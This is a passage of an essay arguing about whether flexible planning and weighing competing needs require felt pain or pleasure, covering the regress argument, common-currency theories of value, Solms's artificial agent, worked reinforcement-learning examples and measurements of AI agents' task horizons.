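A planner can be flexible without being able to question all its goals, so the claim that a flexible planner can question any goal is too strong. A navigation program can predict the travel time on several routes, compare them and choose another when a road closes, all without evaluating whether the trip is worth making. Many animals may plan in a similar way, revising how they get food without questioning why they should want it. If the argument applies only to creatures that reflect on their goals, it is of little use in determining which animals can suffer.

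Even people can question a goal and still act on it before anyone answers. The man in Hume's example can keep exercising after he runs out of reasons to. The regress concerns what would justify a choice. A planner can select a plan without being able to justify the goal behind it, and it stalls only if nothing causes it to select one plan over another.

The claim that justification has to stop somewhere is easier to accept, because a planner with a finite number of goals will have to take something for granted. Even if you arrange your goals in a circle, so that you eat to have the energy to work and work to be able to eat, someone could still ask why you should care about the whole arrangement.

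Bare reports do seem powerless. In the forum essay's thought experiment, anger is just a red tint over everything we see, with no angry feeling. The tint would carry the information but put no pressure on our decisions. That seems right, but the reason might be that the tint isn't connected to the rest of the system. The reading on a fuel gauge doesn't send a car to a petrol station by itself. If you connect the gauge to a navigation program that rules out any route on which the tank would run dry, the same reading changes where the car goes.

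A planner that can question any goal can also ask why it should care that something hurts. Defenders of the argument will say that pain compels us to care, and that we can't reason our way out of it. That is true of most pain, but it means that the planner can't question every goal. An engineer could also make a planner unable to question an unfelt penalty, which would stop the regress just as well.

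### Three meanings of "intrinsic"

The word "intrinsic" makes the argument look stronger than it is, because it can mean at least three things.

A goal can be intrinsic in the sense that the system doesn't derive it from its other goals. I will call such goals underived, since that may be all they have in common. A chess program captures a queen because this helps it win. It doesn't try to win for the sake of anything else, so winning is its underived goal.

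An outcome can also be good or bad for a subject by making the subject's life go better or worse. The burn is bad for the cook in this sense. Most people think that losing isn't bad for a chess program, even though the program chooses moves to avoid it.

Finally, something can be valuable in itself, meaning it is worth having even if it leads to nothing else. Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry take their definition of intrinsic value from philosophers who use the term this way. Many philosophers think pleasure is valuable in itself. Money isn't, because it is good only for what it can buy.

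The example of a miser shows that these meanings differ. He wants money for its own sake, so having it is one of his underived goals. But the money isn't valuable in itself, and hoarding it may well be bad for him. Something can also be bad for a person without affecting any of their goals or feelings, as when a friend betrays them and they never find out (though some philosophers deny that this harms them).

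The regress establishes only that a planner has a goal it doesn't derive from another goal. The chain of questions stops at that goal even if the goal isn't worth pursuing and reaching it isn't good for the planner.

Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry's claim about algorithms mostly concerns what is good for a subject. They may be right that without experience, a reward means nothing to anyone. But that doesn't explain why a reward would have to mean something to a planner before the planner could pursue it, and their own remarks about bacteria suggest that simple organisms, at least, don't need this.

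This ambiguity also affects premise 5. If "matters intrinsically" means that a goal is not derived from another goal, the premise is false, assuming chess programs don't feel anything. If it means that an outcome is good or bad for the subject, the secret betrayal is a likely counterexample. The premise is much more plausible if something matters to you only when you mind about it and would feel bad if it went wrong. Even then, Chalmers's Vulcans would be a counterexample if they could care about science without ever feeling pleasure or pain. If mattering *means* feeling good or bad, premise 4 already includes the conclusion, so someone who doubts that planners need feelings has no reason to accept that premise.

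*Consciousness at sea* raises a further difficulty for the phenomenal worthiness hypothesis and similar views. Even if valence helps animals choose and they always feel it, the feeling might not be what makes it useful. If a quirk of development made every feather blue, birds would fly no better than they would with feathers of another colour. Defenders of the hypothesis have to show that the feeling itself helps animals choose.

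### Why evolution didn't install a single goal

The most direct objection to the regress argument is that a designer could give the planner an objective function, a rule that scores possible outcomes. A chess program needs no feelings to score a win above a loss. For an animal, the rule could consist of fixed penalties, such as 10 for another day of thirst and 100 for a lion attack.

One of several replies in the forum essay is that fixed weights would bypass the planner and leave only an elaborate reflex. That would be true if the weights were attached to actions, but here they are attached to outcomes, so the animal still has to work out which action leads to which outcome. If the chance of an attack at the stream is 20 percent, the expected harm of going there is 20, so the animal should stay away and put up with the thirst. If the lions move off and the chance falls to 5 percent, the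 expected harm falls to 5 and the animal should go, even though the weights have not changed.

Another reply is that goals conflict, so the planner needs either a higher goal to decide between them, which restarts the regress, or something that matters intrinsically. But in this example the weights already determine how much risk the animal will take to relieve a given level of thirst, and it doesn't need a further goal to use them.

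The best reply is that evolution is not a designer and couldn't have installed an objective function of this kind. *Thou Art Godshatter*, an essay about human motivation that doesn't discuss whether planners need consciousness, explains why. It describes a hypothetical creature that cares only about passing on its genes. The creature wouldn't need hunger, because it would eat as long as it knew that starving would prevent it from reproducing. It would also give up fatty food if fat stopped helping it reproduce. According to the essay, such a creature is possible in principle.

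Evolution took a different path because it had to modify the brains that already existed. Long before any animal could reason about distant consequences, brains learned from rewards for things like eating fat. An animal can't foresee that the fat it eats in autumn will help it survive the winter and mate in spring, but it can learn where to find more food that tastes good. When better planners evolved, they used their new abilities to get the old rewards. Replacing those rewards with a single goal would have required a complete redesign and a concept of genetic fitness. People have understood natural selection for less than two centuries.

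This convincingly explains why humans want so many different things. But it rules out only a single overarching goal, and the objection also holds if there are several. Separate goals for water, food and safety, none derived from another goal, are enough to stop the regress, and evolution did give animals goals of this kind.

The history also supports, at most, the claim that feeling is *biologically* necessary. It concerns what evolution could do with the brains it had, so it can't establish a natural or conceptual requirement. Even the biological claim needs evidence that rewards in actual brains work only when they are felt. A reward, in this history, is a signal that makes an animal more likely to repeat what it just did, and evolution could have favoured that signal whether or not the animal felt it.

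Defenders of the argument cite some evidence of this kind. People with akinetic mutism are awake but hardly speak or move, and some later say that nothing mattered to them. Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry describe a blind man who could walk around obstacles without any experience of seeing them, yet relied on a guide in everyday life. These cases fit the idea that people need experience to motivate them, but, as with asymbolia, the brain damage could have removed more than experience.

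## Whether weighing competing needs takes a unified felt representation

A planner usually has several needs at once. A cook, for example, may have a burnt palm, a sauce about to burn and a child reaching for the pan, but can deal with only one at a time. Some theorists argue that weighing such different needs requires feeling, because an animal must bring them together to compare them, and does so in experience.

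But "bringing together" could mean several things. The cook's brain might rate the options on one scale, so that it can compare a blistered palm with a ruined sauce. It might send information about the hand, the pan and the child to one place that determines what the body does next. Or the cook might have a single field of experience that includes the throbbing palm, the smell of the sauce and the sight of the child.

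Competing needs can be compared on a single scale without all the relevant information being brought together in one place. Prices put bread and shoes on one scale, although nobody collects all the information that goes into the prices. Staff at an emergency department's front desk can receive information about every patient without using a single scale, by following a fixed rule such as treating anyone who has stopped breathing before anyone with a broken bone. A navigation program brings tolls and travel times together in one place and compares them on one scale, but few people think it experiences anything. To support the necessity claim, a theorist has to explain why a brain that compares needs on one scale and selects actions in one place must also have one field of experience.

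### One scale of value

Many decision researchers think that brains compare options in a common currency. Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, defines this currency as a single continuous dimension that represents how good or bad each option is likely to be overall. The dimension must represent how much better one option is than another.

Some ways of choosing don't measure how much each option is worth. A condition-action rule, such as "if the plate is hot, let go", links a situation directly to an action. A habit can favour whatever the animal has done most often. A rank order compares the options but leaves out how much better one is than another. Suppose an animal ranks a large meal above a small one, and a small one above nothing, and must choose between a certain small meal and a 50 percent chance of a large one. If the large meal is worth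 10 and the small one 4, the gamble is worth 5 on average, so the animal should take it. If the small meal is worth 6, the animal should take the small meal. The ranking is the same in both cases, so it can't determine which option is better.

Sripada reviews a good deal of evidence that people use a common currency. Two brain regions, the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, respond more strongly to things that are worth more, whether foods, sums of money or attractive faces. Activity there also predicts how people will trade one kind of good for another. Models in which people add up the values of different features, such as a car's cost, safety and style, predict their choices and reaction times well. Brains also seem to use forms of reinforcement learning that combine different rewards, such as food and safety, into one estimate of each action's value.

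Sripada also makes a theoretical argument, which he calls "How else?" Without a common scale, a brain would need a separate exchange rate for each pair of goods, so ten goods would require 45 exchange rates instead of ten values. If one of those goods were a food that stopped being nourishing, the brain would have to revise nine exchange rates instead of one value. This is a good reason to expect a common scale, though evolution doesn't always produce the simplest solution.

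The neuroscientists Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv doubt that brains need such a scale. One of their examples is policy gradients, a group of learning methods in which a program adjusts how often it performs each action without storing the action's value. A program that learns rock-paper-scissors this way ends up playing each move a third of the time. These frequencies guide its choices without representing each move's value. Sripada replies that the program still needed a common currency to learn, because it raised or lowered the frequencies according to its total reward.

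Another difficulty is that the brain seems to have several systems for choosing actions, and their outputs may be in different formats. One system might value option A at 12 and option B at 4, while another only selects B. Sripada suggests that the brain can compare the systems themselves by estimating how accurate, fast and demanding each one is. He cites experiments by Wouter Kool and colleagues in which people relied more on a model of the task when accuracy earned them more, but only if using the model improved their accuracy.

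People also take shortcuts, such as choosing a flat by rent and considering size only if two rents are close. Sripada concedes that people who do this don't choose directly by overall value, but he argues that they use value to learn which shortcuts are worth taking. He has a similar answer to the finding that irrelevant alternatives can change people's choices. Suppose employers are torn between a friendly candidate and a hard-working one. Adding a second friendly candidate tends to reduce how often they choose the first friendly one, but not how often they choose the hard worker. This makes more sense if people work out values as their attention moves between qualities than if each candidate has a fixed value. When people focus on friendliness, the two friendly candidates split the advantage.

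These replies are reasonable, but they loosen the hypothesis, because the currency no longer has to apply to the options or operate when someone chooses. Sripada accepts that the evidence isn't decisive and that the view has exceptions.

His reply about learning also creates a problem for anyone who uses the common currency to defend the necessity claim. If a brain used the scale only while learning, it wouldn't place the options on it when choosing, so the animal couldn't feel their positions on it then. Sripada defines the currency by its effect on decisions. He thinks it probably has many connections with felt pleasure and pain, but he leaves them aside because they are complex.

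### Pleasure as the currency

Theorists disagree about what the common currency measures. Spurrett (2014), in *Philosophers should be interested in 'common currency' claims*, remarks on the variety of candidates, which include biological fitness as well as pleasure and pain. If the currency is pleasure, a single scale for comparing needs already involves feeling.

The physiologist Michel Cabanac defended this view in *Pleasure the common currency* (1992). He pointed out that physiologists studied how animals regulate their temperature, food and water but had no way to compare the strength of these drives, so they couldn't explain which drive an animal follows when two conflict. He proposed that animals and people settle such conflicts by maximising pleasure.

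Salon's *The point of pleasure* (2004) describes one of Cabanac's experiments. He asked people to rate how much they enjoyed a video game and, separately, how unpleasant a room became as he cooled it. When he combined the two, he says, people always stopped as soon as the displeasure of the cold outweighed the pleasure of the game.

Cabanac (1986), in *Money versus pain*, paid ten healthy men to sit against a wall without a seat. Their thighs began to hurt after about 15 seconds, and their pain ratings then rose steadily. The pay ranged from 0.2 to about 7.8 French francs per 20 seconds, with each rate 2.5 times the next lowest. The men held the position longer when the pay was higher. Their time rose linearly with the logarithm of the pay, so each step up in pay added roughly the same number of seconds.

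Both experiments fit a graded scale well, but they are weaker evidence that the scale consists of pleasure. As with the evidence from asymbolia, an evaluation that isn't itself felt could cause both the feeling and the behaviour.

Cabanac's theory is even harder to apply to animals, because he measures an animal's pleasure by what it chooses. By this measure, animals always choose the greater pleasure, and their choices can't show whether they feel any. We would need some other sign of pleasure to test the theory.

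Weighing pain against a reward can also change how intense the pain feels. In *Subjective utility moderates bidirectional effects of conflicting motivations on pain perception*, volunteers could accept a reward together with an electric shock, or refuse both. When the conflict was strong, those who accepted perceived the shock as less intense. Felt pain may still affect the choice, but its intensity isn't simply fixed before people decide.

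### One place for action

Merker (2007), in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex*, agrees that animals need a common currency for their needs, but he mainly argues that they need one place for deciding how to act. An animal has to choose which need to serve, what to go for and how to move. He calls these three choices the "selection triangle" because each depends on the others. If a thirsty animal can see two pools, the better choice may depend on which way the animal is already running, how tired it is, and whether it is also hungry and one pool has food beside it.

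The brain has to combine this information quickly, although it arrives in forms as different as the pattern of light on the retina, the position of a limb and the chemistry of the blood. Whenever the animal turns its head, the image on its retinas moves, even if the pools stay still.

Merker proposes that the brain solves this problem with a simulation. The simulation contains a model of the body inside a model of the world, arranged around a viewpoint in the head, and the animal's needs influence what happens in it. He thinks the body and world we experience are this simulation, and our feelings are the needs that influence it.

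Merker uses breathing as an example. People breathe without noticing as long as their blood gases stay within normal limits, but they feel a panicky need for air if the gases go too far out of range. His explanation is that they may then have to clear their airway or climb out of a pit full of carbon dioxide, so the need for air suddenly matters for choosing what to pursue and how to move.

Merker (2013), in *The efference cascade, consciousness, and its self*, adds an argument based on neuron counts. The neocortex has about 20 billion neurons, but only about 100,000 motor neurons carry its influence to the muscles. The brain therefore has to condense an enormous amount of information before the body can act on it. He thinks the brain does this by keeping a single running estimate of the animal's surroundings, its needs and how its body is moving, and that the contents of this estimate are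 what we experience.

Merker places the core of this system in the upper brainstem, below the cortex. The best evidence for this location is that rats can still climb, swim, play and mate after researchers remove their cortex, and some can raise pups. This suggests that much of the combining of needs with actions happens below the cortex, but it doesn't show that the rats feel anything. Coenen (2007), in *Consciousness without a cortex, but what kind of consciousness is this?*, accepts that the midbrain is crucial for being awake, but thinks that phenomenal consciousness needs the cortex and the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. Collerton and Perry (2007) object that Merker defines consciousness so broadly that it is hard to find an animal with a brain that lacks it.

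It is also unclear how much an animal needs a central system of this kind. Merker notes that an ant without its brain can still perform many complex behaviours if something stimulates its body, though it no longer responds to anything at a distance. He also grants that the three choices in the triangle can affect behaviour independently, though combining them saves resources and improves decisions. If this system is conscious, his argument explains why consciousness would be useful, but a brain could still weigh its needs without it, though less effectively.

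His best reason for linking the simulation to experience is that they have the same structure. We seem to look out from a point behind the bridge of the nose at a world that stays still when we turn our heads. This arrangement would benefit a system for aiming the eyes and head. This is decent evidence that experience and the control of action are closely connected in humans.

But a self-driving car also combines its sensor data into one model of its surroundings, with itself at the centre, and uses the model to choose its next movement. If its designers added a need, by making it look for a charger when its battery runs low, it would have a version of the whole triangle. Most people would still doubt that it felt anything. Merker could reply that the right structure simply is consciousness, and that the car's model is too unlike a brain's. That would be a form of the identity claim, and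 he would have to say exactly which structure he meant.

*The olfactory system as the gateway to the neural correlates of consciousness* makes the narrower proposal that consciousness is necessary when two plans compete for the same muscles. People who hold their breath feel the urge to breathe, and people who refrain from dropping a hot dish feel the urge to let go. According to this proposal, without consciousness only one of the two plans could influence the action.

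People do usually seem to be aware of such conflicts. But anti-lock brakes adjust the pressure on a wheel using both the driver's foot and a program that stops the wheel from locking, so two signals can jointly control one device without a felt conflict. The proposal is about human muscles and brains, so this example doesn't refute it. To support the proposal, researchers would have to show that people can't combine conflicting plans when they are unaware of the conflict, not just that they are often aware of it.

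### Needs that do not add up

Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, start from situations where reflexes and habits fail. Most mammals breathe automatically, which normally keeps their blood gases in balance. In a burning building the air contains too much carbon dioxide, so breathing as usual no longer works. In their account, animals without feelings would try things more or less at random and escape only by luck. An animal that can feel itself suffocating can tell whether its actions are helping and, if they aren't, try something else before it is too late.

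The animal in the fire is overheating as well as suffocating. Solms and colleagues argue that it can't treat these two needs as amounts of the same thing. If it did, 8 out of 10 for overheating and 8 out of 10 for suffocation would add up to a "total need" of 16 out of 20. The animal could then reduce the total by moving away from the flames and ignoring the lack of oxygen, and it would suffocate. They conclude that needs are separate categories, and that an animal has to meet each one in its own right.

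They are right that a plain sum can miss how close an animal is to death. Let (*h*, *s*) be an animal's levels of overheating and suffocation, where 10 on either scale is fatal. From (8, 8), the animal could reduce overheating by 6 and reach (2, 8), or reduce both by 3 and reach (5, 5). The sum is 10 in both cases, although the animal is much closer to death at (2, 8).

But we can also combine the scores into a single number without just adding them. Suppose each situation gets a penalty of 1/(10 − *h*) + 1/(10 − *s*). The penalty is 1/8 + 1/2, or 0.625, for (2, 8) and 1/5 + 1/5, or 0.4, for (5, 5), so the second situation is now clearly better.

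| Overheating | Suffocation | Plain sum | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 16 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 | 0.625 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 10.1 |

The difference is clearest in the last row, where an animal that is perfectly cool but almost suffocated has the lowest sum in the table and by far the highest cost. As either need approaches 10, that need's part of the cost grows without limit, and doing better on the other need can't make up for it. A single number can therefore protect each need separately if the formula takes the needs as separate inputs.

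Solms and colleagues accept something close to this. In a technical note, they say that an agent must ultimately use one criterion to choose between courses of action. Theirs is expected free energy, roughly a score that improves when an action should bring the agent closer to the states it prefers and reduce its uncertainty. They insist only that the agent compute it from a model that keeps the needs distinct. This differs from the common currency less than it seems to, because Sripada also allows the value of something to depend on how much the animal already has, so that water is worth much more to a dehydrated animal than to one that has just drunk.

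Solms and colleagues also point out that two needs, like weight and height, differ in quality rather than quantity, and they suggest that this might be the evolutionary basis of qualia. But "quality" can mean either the kind of thing being measured or the way something feels. Weight and height differ in the first sense, and a spreadsheet can keep them in separate columns without any feeling being involved. The felt difference between being too hot and being short of air seems to be something more. An animal that must keep its needs separate has to distinguish heat from suffocation, but it doesn't follow that each need has to feel like something.

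### An agent with three needs

Solms and his colleagues have built an artificial agent on these principles. It lives in a simple virtual world and has three needs, which it must keep within limits to "survive". One part of the program tracks the true state of the agent's body and surroundings, which the agent can never access. At each step, the agent receives a limited set of observations, infers how its body is doing, and sends back an action. Solms and his colleagues call the boundary between the agent and everything else a Markov blanket, which means that the two sides influence each other only through these observations and actions.

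The agent then gives priority to one need, based on how its three needs compare, what opportunities it has now and what it expects later. The priority therefore doesn't always go to the need furthest from its ideal level. Solms and colleagues compare this to someone whose bladder is filling up during a long lecture. The person may not feel the need to urinate until the lecture ends and they can act on it, unless it becomes too urgent to wait. The agent looks for a way to meet the chosen need and revises its plan as new observations come in, while handling its other needs with fixed routines.

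Solms and colleagues think that in animals, and certainly in humans, the need with priority is the one that is felt. They ask how to find out whether this is also true of their agent. At a 2024 conference in Kathmandu, researchers on animal and artificial consciousness voted informally on which test gives the most compelling evidence that a non-human agent is conscious, and they chose hedonic place preference. Zebrafish, for example, return to places where they received certain drugs, although the drugs don't nourish them. A natural explanation is that they liked the feeling.

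Solms and colleagues predict that their agent would behave in a similar way. The agent might learn that certain signals reliably lead to something it needs, then find the same signals in a place that doesn't meet the need. It should infer that it has an opportunity, prioritize that need and keep returning until the need becomes great enough to override the misleading signals. They argue for this prediction but don't report an experiment in which the agent behaved this way.

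They also concede that passing the test wouldn't show that the agent feels anything, because a zombie with a faulty sensor could register cocaine as nutritious and keep seeking it. They add that such a zombie would soon run out of fuel, whereas their agent would eventually correct its mistake. But a designer could give the zombie a slow fuel gauge that overrides the faulty sensor once the tank is nearly empty. The zombie would then correct its mistake too, and we still wouldn't have a reason to think it felt anything.

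Solms and colleagues focus on the mechanism. The agent has to infer its own condition from limited evidence, so it can be wrong about its needs and more or less confident about how to meet them. They think these changes in confidence are the physical basis of its feelings, if it has any. Yet they say in another note that the agent revises its plans in response to new observations, not because it represents its own uncertainty. The uncertainty is a property of its beliefs, which are probability distributions, and its main effect is to make the agent look for information. That makes "felt uncertainty" a surprisingly strong description of what the program does, since a weather forecast can also be uncertain, and lead someone to collect more data, without feeling unsure.

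### What is left for feeling to do

Organisms often can't predict what their actions will do, and Solms and colleagues argue that feeling helps them choose in those cases. A formula that combines an animal's needs can rank the exits from a burning building only if the animal can predict what it will find at each one. If it can, it is hard to see what feeling would add. Otherwise, the animal has to act and keep track of how things are going. A person who crawls along the floor and finds it easier to breathe will keep crawling, and will turn back if breathing gets harder. On this account, the feeling of suffocation changes what the person does, so it is more than a by-product.

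An animal in an unfamiliar situation needs this kind of feedback. But a robot with a carbon dioxide meter could also compare each reading with the last one and turn back when the readings got worse. It could track how reliable its predictions had been and explore more when they were poor. This is very close to what the artificial agent does, so uncertainty alone doesn't explain why the feedback has to be felt.

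Solms and colleagues think that in a system that has its own needs and must infer its own condition, this process is a computation when described from outside and a feeling for the system itself. If this identity claim is true, it is a mistake to ask what feeling adds to the feedback. But they can't establish the claim by showing that the feedback is useful, because it would be just as useful if nobody felt it.

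A shortage of oxygen is bad for the animal and not for the universe, different needs differ in quality, and only some needs become salient at any time. Solms and colleagues think that a state with all these features must be a feeling. But each feature can also be understood without experience. A flat battery is bad for a robot's continued operation, and the robot can keep its battery level separate from its temperature and deal with one of them first. Solms and colleagues need to explain why these features together produce a point of view that someone has, rather than a model with limited information.

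The account from Solms and colleagues also challenges the idea that animals weigh their needs in experience because, if it is right, at least some of the weighing happens before there is anything to feel. In Cabanac's cold room, people felt the cold and enjoyed the game, and they supposedly compared the two feelings. For Solms and colleagues, the brain compares needs to determine which one will be felt. Someone who doesn't notice their bladder during a lecture hasn't compared two feelings, because their brain has prioritized the lecture before they feel the discomfort. Feeling may then guide what they do about the prioritized need, and this could affect the next comparison.

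## How a system can plan around costs with no assumption of feeling

Navigation programs and robots with gauges are easy examples of planners that presumably feel nothing. How good they are as examples depends on what they compute, and the basic mathematics is simple enough to do by hand.

### Planning by adding up rewards

Suppose a program controls a simulated animal that needs water. The program represents each situation the animal could be in, such as standing in a particular place, as a state. In each state, the animal can take several actions. A transition model gives the probability that a particular action will lead to each possible next state. Every step also produces a reward, which is just a number, and a negative reward is a computed cost. A discount factor between 0 and 1, written γ (gamma), makes later rewards count for less.

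To evaluate a course of action, the program predicts the rewards *r*₀, *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on that it would bring, and adds them up:

total = *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + γ³*r*₃ + …

If the outcome is uncertain, the program averages the possible totals, weighting each by its probability. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the value of a state in the same way, as the expected discounted sum of the rewards that follow it. The program then chooses the action with the highest total.

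Suppose γ is 0.9 and the animal can reach water by two routes. The short route goes through thorns, which carry an immediate penalty of 6, and reaches water worth 10 one step later. The detour avoids the thorns but carries an effort penalty of 1 on each of three steps before it reaches the same water.

| Route | Rewards, step by step | Total | Total if the water is worth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | −6, 10 | 3 | 12 |
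| Detour | −1, −1, −1, 10 | 4.58 | 11.87 |

The short route's total is −6 + 0.9 × 10, or 3. The detour's is −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 0.729 × 10, or 4.58, so the animal takes the detour. If the animal gets thirstier and the water's value doubles while the penalty for the thorns stays at 6, the totals become 12 and 11.87, and the animal goes through the thorns.

The program would also change its route if the risk changed, as in the earlier example of the lions at the stream. So we have described flexible planning without assuming that anything hurts. We have also described a motivational trade-off, since how far the animal avoids harm depends on the reward at stake.

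In larger problems, a program can't list every route, so it works backwards from the end. *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* (2023) gives the standard equation for the value *Q* of taking action *a* in state *s*:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ *P*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

*R* is the immediate reward, and *P* is the probability of arriving in state *s*′. The sum covers every state the action might lead to, and "max" means that the calculation uses the value of the best action available there. On the detour, the last step before the water is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10, or 8. The step before that is worth −1 + 0.9 × 8, or 6.2, and the first is worth −1 + 0.9 × 6.2, which is 4.58 again.

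A habit can use the same kind of rating without a transition model. The animal tries each route many times, and the program stores a rating for each, which it adjusts after every trip. Suppose the learned ratings are 3 for the short route and 4.58 for the detour when the water's value doubles. The stored ratings don't change, so the animal still takes the detour. Further trips gradually raise the detour's rating towards 11.87, but the short route's rating stays at 3 until the animal tries it again, so it might never find out that the short route is now better. A designer could store separate ratings for each level of thirst, but the animal would still have to learn each one from experience, while the planner can switch routes the first time it is this thirsty.

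Where a cost came from doesn't change how the program uses it, so the fact that a programmer set the cost of thorns at 6 is no reason to deny that the program weighs harm.

### Does the program have anything negative in it?

The −6 makes the animal avoid the thorns, but a positive score would do the same if the alternatives scored higher. The minus sign alone therefore doesn't make the score the program's version of pain.

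Suppose we add 7 to the reward at every step, forever, even after the animal has drunk. The thorns are now worth 1, each step of the detour 6 and the water 17. An endless series of 7s, discounted at 0.9, adds up to 7/(1 − 0.9), or 70, so the totals rise from 3 and 4.58 to 73 and 74.58, or from 12 and 11.87 to 82 and 81.87 when the animal is very thirsty. The animal makes the same choices as before, although the program no longer contains a negative number. *Relative Value Learning* (2026) proves that adding (1 − γ)*c* to every reward raises every value by *c* and leaves the differences between actions unchanged.

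If the rewards stopped when the animal reached the water, instead of continuing for ever, it would collect four 7s on the detour and only two on the short route. For the very thirsty animal, the detour would total about 35.9 and the short route 25.3, so it would take the detour. This suggests a natural zero for any creature whose rewards can end, for example when it dies. A future is negative if the creature would do better to stop altogether. But falling below this zero can't be what makes a burn bad, because people who burn a hand don't usually prefer to die. A designer can also assign a value to stopping, and a value of 70 restores the original ranking.

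The sign of the rewards can also affect how a program learns. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) reports that subtracting a constant from every reward made a program learn much faster in a simple navigation task. If the ratings start at zero and every action the program tries scores below zero, untried actions have higher ratings, so the program explores them. Adding a constant instead makes the program favor actions it has already tried.

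*Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that shifting the rewards badly disrupted a common learning method. The method limits the size of each update, and the program used most of that limit to correct its estimates of value, leaving little for improving its choices. When the researchers separated the two kinds of update, the sign of the rewards was no longer the main influence on performance.

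Both effects depend on details other than the sign. In the navigation task, if we also shifted the starting ratings by the right amount, the program would explore exactly as it did before. So we can't infer negative valence from either a program's minus signs or its choices.

The same problem arises with real animals. When a rat avoids a shock, its choice shows that it ranks the shock below the alternative, but the choice alone doesn't show whether the shock is bad for it or just less good. An unpleasant experience is obviously different from a less pleasant one, and the cook's burn is clearly unpleasant. If felt badness consists in playing a role in planning, that role must include more than a position in a ranking.

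### Baselines and prediction errors

One way to restore the sign is to compare each reward with a baseline. An ordinary step, on which nothing happens, was worth 0 before the shift and is worth 7 after it. The thorns were worth −6 and are now worth 1. In both versions they are 6 below an ordinary step, so they still count as negative by this measure.

The baseline is hard to choose. We could instead use the average reward on the route, which is 2 for the short route, and the thorns would then be 8 below it. We could also use whatever the system is accustomed to, but that would count constant suffering as neutral, and severe pain is still unpleasant for someone who has had it for years. A fixed baseline avoids this problem, but then we need a reason to put it in one place rather than another.

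Another proposal places valence in prediction error, the difference between how things turn out and how the system expected them to turn out. If *V* is the value the planner expects from a state, the error on a step from *s* to *s*′ is

*r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

An error is positive when things are going better than expected and negative when they are going worse. Gradual changes to a habit's ratings normally depend on these errors. The shift also leaves the errors unchanged, because adding 7 to each reward adds 70 to each value, and 7 + 0.9 × 70 − 70 = 0. This gives prediction error an advantage over raw reward as an account of valence.

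But this account has trouble with expected pain. When the animal is very thirsty, its best plan goes through the thorns and is worth 12 at the start. After the thorns, it expects water worth 20 on the next step, so the error as it goes through them is −6 + 0.9 × 20 − 12 = 0. The account doesn't count the thorns as negative, because they are no worse than the animal expected. But people who know that an injection will hurt, and think it is worth it, still find it unpleasant.

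A defender could say that the relevant prediction is about the body rather than the plan. Intact skin is the "expected" condition, and the needle violates that expectation however well the person foresaw it. This explains injections better, but "expected" now means something close to "preferred" or "normal for a healthy body". That makes the proposal a version of the baseline account, and the defender has to justify the choice of baseline.

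We can't tell from the planner's behaviour which account is right. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping* proves that we can give every state an arbitrary number Φ and add γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for each step without changing which plan is best. Every total from a given starting point shifts by the same amount, whichever route the planner takes. If we choose *V* as Φ, the new rewards are exactly the prediction errors. A planner that scores the thorns as −6 could therefore behave just like one that scores them as 0. To find out whether either has negative valence, we would need to examine the mechanism and have a theory of which parts matter.

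### How far existing AI agents can plan

Choosing between two routes is far simpler than most human planning, so a defender of the necessity claim could say that only more open-ended planning requires experience. But engineers now build AI agents that carry out much longer and less predictable tasks. Such an agent is usually a language model, a program trained to produce text, with tools that let it run code and receive the results.

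METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. Length is the time a human expert needs, so the horizon measures difficulty and not how long the agent can run by itself. METR's typical example of a task lasting several hours is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. Completing such a task is good evidence of flexible behaviour, because a fixed list of steps would soon fail.

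The horizons have grown quickly. METR estimates about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026 (Lee 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). The second estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could solve some of METR's hardest tasks.

In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), METR found that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that models can finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

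These lengths are not a simple scale of planning ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising a system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

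Agents also do worse on messier work. Faisal reports that METR asked models to design evaluations it could use in its own research, and none of the designs was good enough. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from inside AI companies to estimate the length of real research tasks that agents complete 80 percent of the time. After adjusting for unclear tasks and faulty tools, Naam estimates about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI.

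These results matter a lot for replacing a research team, but less for whether planning requires experience. A single unfeeling system that sometimes planned flexibly would show that it doesn't, even if the system often failed, as people often do on long projects.

Completing a software task doesn't show how an agent did it. We can see the two-route program make predictions and compare them, so it plans by definition. A language model might reach a similar result partly by reusing patterns from its training, which is more like habit. That seems unlikely to explain a week of debugging unfamiliar code, but whether the model planned is harder to check than it is for the two-route program. These tasks also provide little evidence about weighing pain, since nothing in them harms the agent. Researchers have offered language models points for accepting stipulated pain, but that evidence raises separate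 questions.

### Do all artificial systems have a fixed objective?

A defender of the necessity claim might reply that artificial systems don't choose in the relevant sense, because they only carry out objectives that somebody built into them. This description fits chess engines and the two-route program, which uses its rewards whenever it plans.

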